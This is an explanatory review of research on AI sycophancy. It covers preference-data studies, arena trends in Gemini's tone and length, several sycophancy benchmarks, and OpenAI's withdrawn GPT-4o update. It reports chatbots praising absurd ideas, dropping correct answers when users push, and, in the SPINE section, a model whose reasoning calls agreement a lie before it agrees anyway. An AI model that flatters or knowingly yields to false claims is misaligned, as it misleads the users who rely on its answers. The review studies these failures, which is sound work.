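Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and found that researchers use the word for different behaviors. Some mean deferring to the user's position, for example by abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. Others mean flattering or comforting the user as a person. A chatbot can do one without the other, for instance by correcting a user's arithmetic while calling the attempt brilliant. Of 106 experts they surveyed, 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI, but the experts disagreed about which behaviors qualify. Most considered unearned praise sycophantic but did not reach similar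 agreement about softened criticism.

### Why training on preferences can produce sycophancy

If raters tend to choose answers that agree with them, a reward model trained on their choices will score agreement highly, and the chatbot will learn to agree. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation early on in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they examined. In a regression on existing preference data, a match with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

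Sharma and colleagues also optimized answers against the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. This increased some forms of sycophancy and decreased others.

An answer can agree with the user because the user is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. One of their three datasets consists of arena votes. They judged whether each user's claim was valid and graded each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable answer was preferred than the less agreeable one.

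| User's claim | Arena votes | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or personal claims | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or personal claims | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

Community Alignment is a collection of choices by people in five countries, built to study differences in values.

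In about half of the arena comparisons, both answers were equally agreeable. In the rest, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time, equivalent to a lead of a little over 60 points. As with the arena's figures for tone, this probably overstates the effect of agreeableness, because the more agreeable answer may also have come from a better model.

The last row is the most worrying for the arena, because someone who insists that it was fair to read a partner's messages may well vote for the answer that takes their side. The arena gap was also larger when the stakes were high (16.3 points) than when they were low (7.8). But the group of invalid moral claims may be small. The researchers required only that it have at least 100 cases, and with 100 the margin of error would be about 14 points either way. They also found that, overall, winning arena answers were only slightly more likely to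 agree when they should have objected.

Preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested three small open models after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, all three already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4 percentage points.

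This is good evidence that the preference stage is not the only cause, but it does not rule out the influence of human preferences. The example answers may come from a larger chatbot that has already learned to please people, as could have happened with Gemma 3. The three models also learned directly from pairs of chosen and rejected answers, without the separate reward model that Google uses for Gemini.

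Yang and colleagues' results suggest that training a model with rewards a computer can check, such as those for correct mathematics, does not stop it from echoing users' politics. Google said it was using more of these rewards for Gemini 2.5. Two of the three models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, went through a final stage of such training. In a test where users describe their political beliefs and then ask for the model's opinion, OLMo 3 sided with the user 82% of the time before this stage and 94% after it. Tülu 3 started at 92% and rose only slightly.

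### Length, formatting and tone

Caoui compared released arena battles from the summer of 2024 with battles from April to July 2025. Across all companies, the average answer grew from 563 to 995 tokens, and the number of bold passages rose from 6 to 18. The share of upbeat answers rose from 12% to 18%, and the share with an emoji from 2% to 15%. The share with assertive wording, such as "You should do X", rose from 42% to 48%, while the share with tentative wording fell slightly.

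Caoui then compared individual models, accounting for topic and date. Google's and OpenAI's models became more assertive over time, while Anthropic's stayed about the same. The tone of Google's, OpenAI's and Meta's models also shifted toward phrases such as "That's a great question!", while Anthropic's hardly changed. Google's and xAI's models wrote the longest answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro included a table in 24% of its answers, which Anthropic's models rarely did.

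More assertive wording may be justified if a model gives more accurate answers, and both companies' models improved a great deal in that year. Caoui's classifier measured only the wording, not whether the confidence was justified.

Caoui's charts appear to list each company's models from the lowest value to the highest, so they also allow a rough comparison of Gemini versions. The experimental model from August 2024, 0801, was Google's first to rank number one. It wrote longer answers than the May version of 1.5 Pro but was less upbeat, so a more cheerful tone does not explain its rank.

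The three versions of 2.5 Pro changed in a different way.

| | March 2025 | May 2025 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Longest | Shortest | Middle |
| Upbeat tone | Least | Middle | Most |
| Bold text | Least | Middle | Most |
| Difficulty of the writing | Hardest | Middle | Easiest |

These are only ranks, so some of the differences may be too small to matter. But all three versions date from the same spring, and every measure except length moved in one direction. By June, 2.5 Pro was the most upbeat of the 15 Google models in the comparison.

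Some users on Reddit and Google's developer forum also complained that the May version was worse than the March one at everything except coding, and that later versions opened by praising the user's question. These accounts are anecdotal, and satisfied users seldom post. Few of those who complained had tried the same prompts on both versions.

When Google announced the June version, it said it had improved the model's style and structure in response to feedback on the previous version, and it promised better-formatted answers. So at least some of the extra formatting was deliberate. Google also advertised a 24-point gain on LMArena in the same announcement.

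### Why early tests disagreed about Gemini

Two sycophancy tests from 2025 gave opposite results for Gemini. *SycEval*, by Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, ranked Gemini 1.5 Pro the most sycophantic of three models, while *ELEPHANT* ranked a Gemini model the least sycophantic of eight. Ye and colleagues cite the two tests as an example of researchers measuring different things and calling them all sycophancy.

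*SycEval* asked three models mathematical and medical questions on their default settings, disputed each answer and recorded whether the model changed it. Gemini changed its answer in 62% of cases and ChatGPT, the lowest, in 57%. But *SycEval* also counts a change from a wrong answer to a right one as sycophancy. Across all three models, answers changed in 58% of cases, with 44% going from wrong to right and only 15% from right to wrong. Most users want a model to accept a valid correction, so the overall rates are weak evidence of a fault in Gemini.

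*ELEPHANT* tests how chatbots treat people who ask for personal advice. It measures social sycophancy, which it defines as protecting the user's self-image too much. A chatbot might reassure someone who behaved badly, or avoid telling them what to do. All the models did this far more often than people who answered the same kind of question, so Gemini's good rank is only relative. But it suggests that a model can be easy to argue out of an answer and still be comparatively frank about someone's behavior.

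### Google's claim about Gemini 3

When Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it described the model's answers as concise and direct, offering insight instead of flattery. The model took first place on LMArena at the same time.

*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) tested eight Gemini variants from three generations for sycophancy, using 350 prompts that invited it in seven ways, including false premises, appeals to authority and demands for praise. A judge model scored each answer from 1 (neutral) to 5 (enthusiastic validation). Without special instructions, the average score was 1.90 for Gemini 2.0, 2.64 for Gemini 2.5 and 2.01 for Gemini 3.

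The largest differences came from prompts that demanded praise.

| Generation | Flash | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 2.77 | — |
| Gemini 2.5 | 3.66 | 4.15 |
| Gemini 3 | 2.64 | 3.19 |

In one case, a user claimed to have invented a color called "Blellow" and asked to be told it was a breakthrough. The Gemini model being tested called the user a visionary and brought up Leonardo da Vinci.

Gemini 3 was less flattering than Gemini 2.5, as Google claimed, but it only returned to about the level of Gemini 2.0, so the change doesn't show lasting progress. Its score of 3.19 still indicates a lot of flattery on a scale that starts at 1.

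The audit has serious weaknesses. The main judge was Gemini 3 Pro, which also had the best overall score of the eight variants. Keough checked it against DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, whose scores were lower by about the same amount for each generation, so Gemini 3 Pro does not seem to have favored its own generation. The human check was much weaker. The five raters included Keough and three family members, and their severity ratings correlated with the judge's at only 0.23. The jump at Gemini 2.5 is large and consistent enough to take seriously, unlike the small differences between variants.

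Keough collected the audit's answers between October 2025 and January 2026, long after Google had replaced the March and May versions of 2.5 Pro. The results therefore can't show whether flattery grew during the spring of 2025.

Google claims that Gemini 3 is concise, but no comparable test covers that claim. Caoui's data end in July 2025, before Gemini 3 came out. The arena began adjusting for answer length by default in May 2025, so Google had less to gain there from long answers when it launched Gemini 3.

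### Gemini under pressure in 2026

Newer tests use longer conversations, in which a language model plays a user who keeps pushing. Gemini did badly in two of them.

In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user send five messages to each of eight models. In their running example, a team lead suspects, without evidence, that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose and wants help with a complaint. A model passes if it acknowledges the frustration and still maintains that nothing proves intent, and fails if it gives in when the user writes "I need you to take my side."

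Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 64% of the 390 sycophancy scenarios, the highest rate of the eight models. GPT-6 Astra failed 27% and Grok 4.6 failed 26%. About a third of all failures were severe, and the rest were limited lapses, such as one unjustified sentence in an otherwise sound answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash had written the first drafts of the scenarios, and it is unclear how this affected its score. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed only 42%, even though the researchers chose between alternative scenarios by picking ones it failed, which should have put it at a disadvantage.

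When a system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) put accuracy first, Gemini's failure rate dropped from 64% to 7%. But Gemini also became cold. In a separate set of scenarios, the share of conversations in which it ignored or misrepresented the user's feelings rose from under 6% to 42%. When a third prompt told it to be both firm and warm, it failed 25% of the sycophancy scenarios without becoming colder. Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned that prompt to their own test, so it may work less well elsewhere.

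*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a harsher test. Its simulated user never accepts a correction and keeps pressing the model for up to 25 turns. A model counted as collapsing only if it stated the false claim or stereotype as a general truth. The table gives the share of 100 items on which each model had collapsed.

| Model | False facts, 5 turns | False facts, 25 turns | Stereotypes, 5 turns | Stereotypes, 25 turns |
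|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

Gemini also has the highest rates in the five-turn figures, which are closer to real use than the 25-turn ones. Few people would argue with a chatbot for 25 turns about how traffic lights detect cars, one of the test's topics. Claude Sonnet 5 was both a judge and a test subject, so its own scores may be too favorable, but that can't explain the gap between Gemini and GPT-5.6 Terra. For 6 of the 100 false facts, Gemini did not know the right answer to begin with.

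Few of the other collapses happened because the model didn't know the correct position. In models whose reasoning Tang and colleagues could read, the correct position still appeared in the reasoning in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analyzed. DeepSeek's model, for example, described agreeing about the traffic lights as a lie in its reasoning, then agreed anyway.

These results do not make Gemini the most sycophantic family in every setting, because its models resisted escalating pushback in medical conversations better than OpenAI's and Anthropic's did. The results also do not directly contradict Google's claim about Gemini 3, since a model can stop flattering its users and still give in when they insist. But people who heard that Gemini 3 would tell them what they needed to hear would reasonably have expected it to stick to a correct answer for more than five turns.

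### OpenAI's withdrawn update

A chatbot can become sycophantic for reasons unrelated to LMArena. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of it praising absurd business plans and endorsing bad decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

OpenAI said it had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT. Together with other changes, it said, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users in a trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead with the launch.

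OpenAI's case shows that feedback from a company's own users can make a model more flattering, as critics fear arena votes do. Google has hundreds of millions of Gemini users, so it could have run into the same problem even without the arena. But Google has published no comparable account of how 2.5 Pro's tone changed, and OpenAI's mistake is not evidence that Google made it too.

### Separating the arena from other causes

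The changes in Gemini have four possible explanations. Google may have tuned the model for arena votes or for feedback from its own users. The people it pays to rate answers may have preferred warmer, longer ones. Or Gemini may have changed along with the rest of the industry, for instance because developers train on text that other chatbots wrote.

Anthropic's models competed in the same arena over the same period and their tone hardly changed, so companies evidently can avoid drifting toward more flattering or wordy answers. But OpenAI and Meta moved in the same direction as Google, so the trend doesn't need an explanation specific to Google.

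Gemini 3 flattered users less than Gemini 2.5 did, which is the best evidence against the simple explanation that competing for LMArena votes makes models more flattering. Both models took first place, so a model can lead without flattering as much as 2.5 Pro did. Google may still have made 2.5 Pro more cheerful to win votes. If so, it later either found a better way to win them or decided that the flattery was driving users away.

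The arena also probably didn't cause Gemini's worst results, which came under sustained pressure. Voters can easily reward a compliment in the opening line, but most never see how a model reacts when they push back, because arena conversations in Caoui's data average 1.3 turns. In the test by Pulipaka and colleagues, 94% of the failures came after the first reply.

Some sycophancy comes from how a product uses the model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. Arena voters are anonymous, so a model could be more sycophantic in an app that remembers its users than in the arena.

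Google could settle much of this with data it already has, by running a sycophancy test on every private variant it entered in the arena and publishing the results beside the arena scores. If the variants it released were consistently more flattering than the ones it rejected, selection by votes would be a likely cause. If flattery jumped when a new batch of user feedback entered training, feedback from the product would be the cause. Testing each stage separately, as Yang and colleagues did, would show how much of the flattery came from paid raters and how much was there before.

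Outside researchers could try something similar on a small scale by testing for sycophancy in the nine copies of Llama that Frick and colleagues trained with different reward models and entered in the arena. Nobody appears to have done this. If the copies that gained the most votes also praised bad ideas more or abandoned correct answers sooner, that would link arena success to sycophancy far more directly than any comparison of finished Gemini models can.
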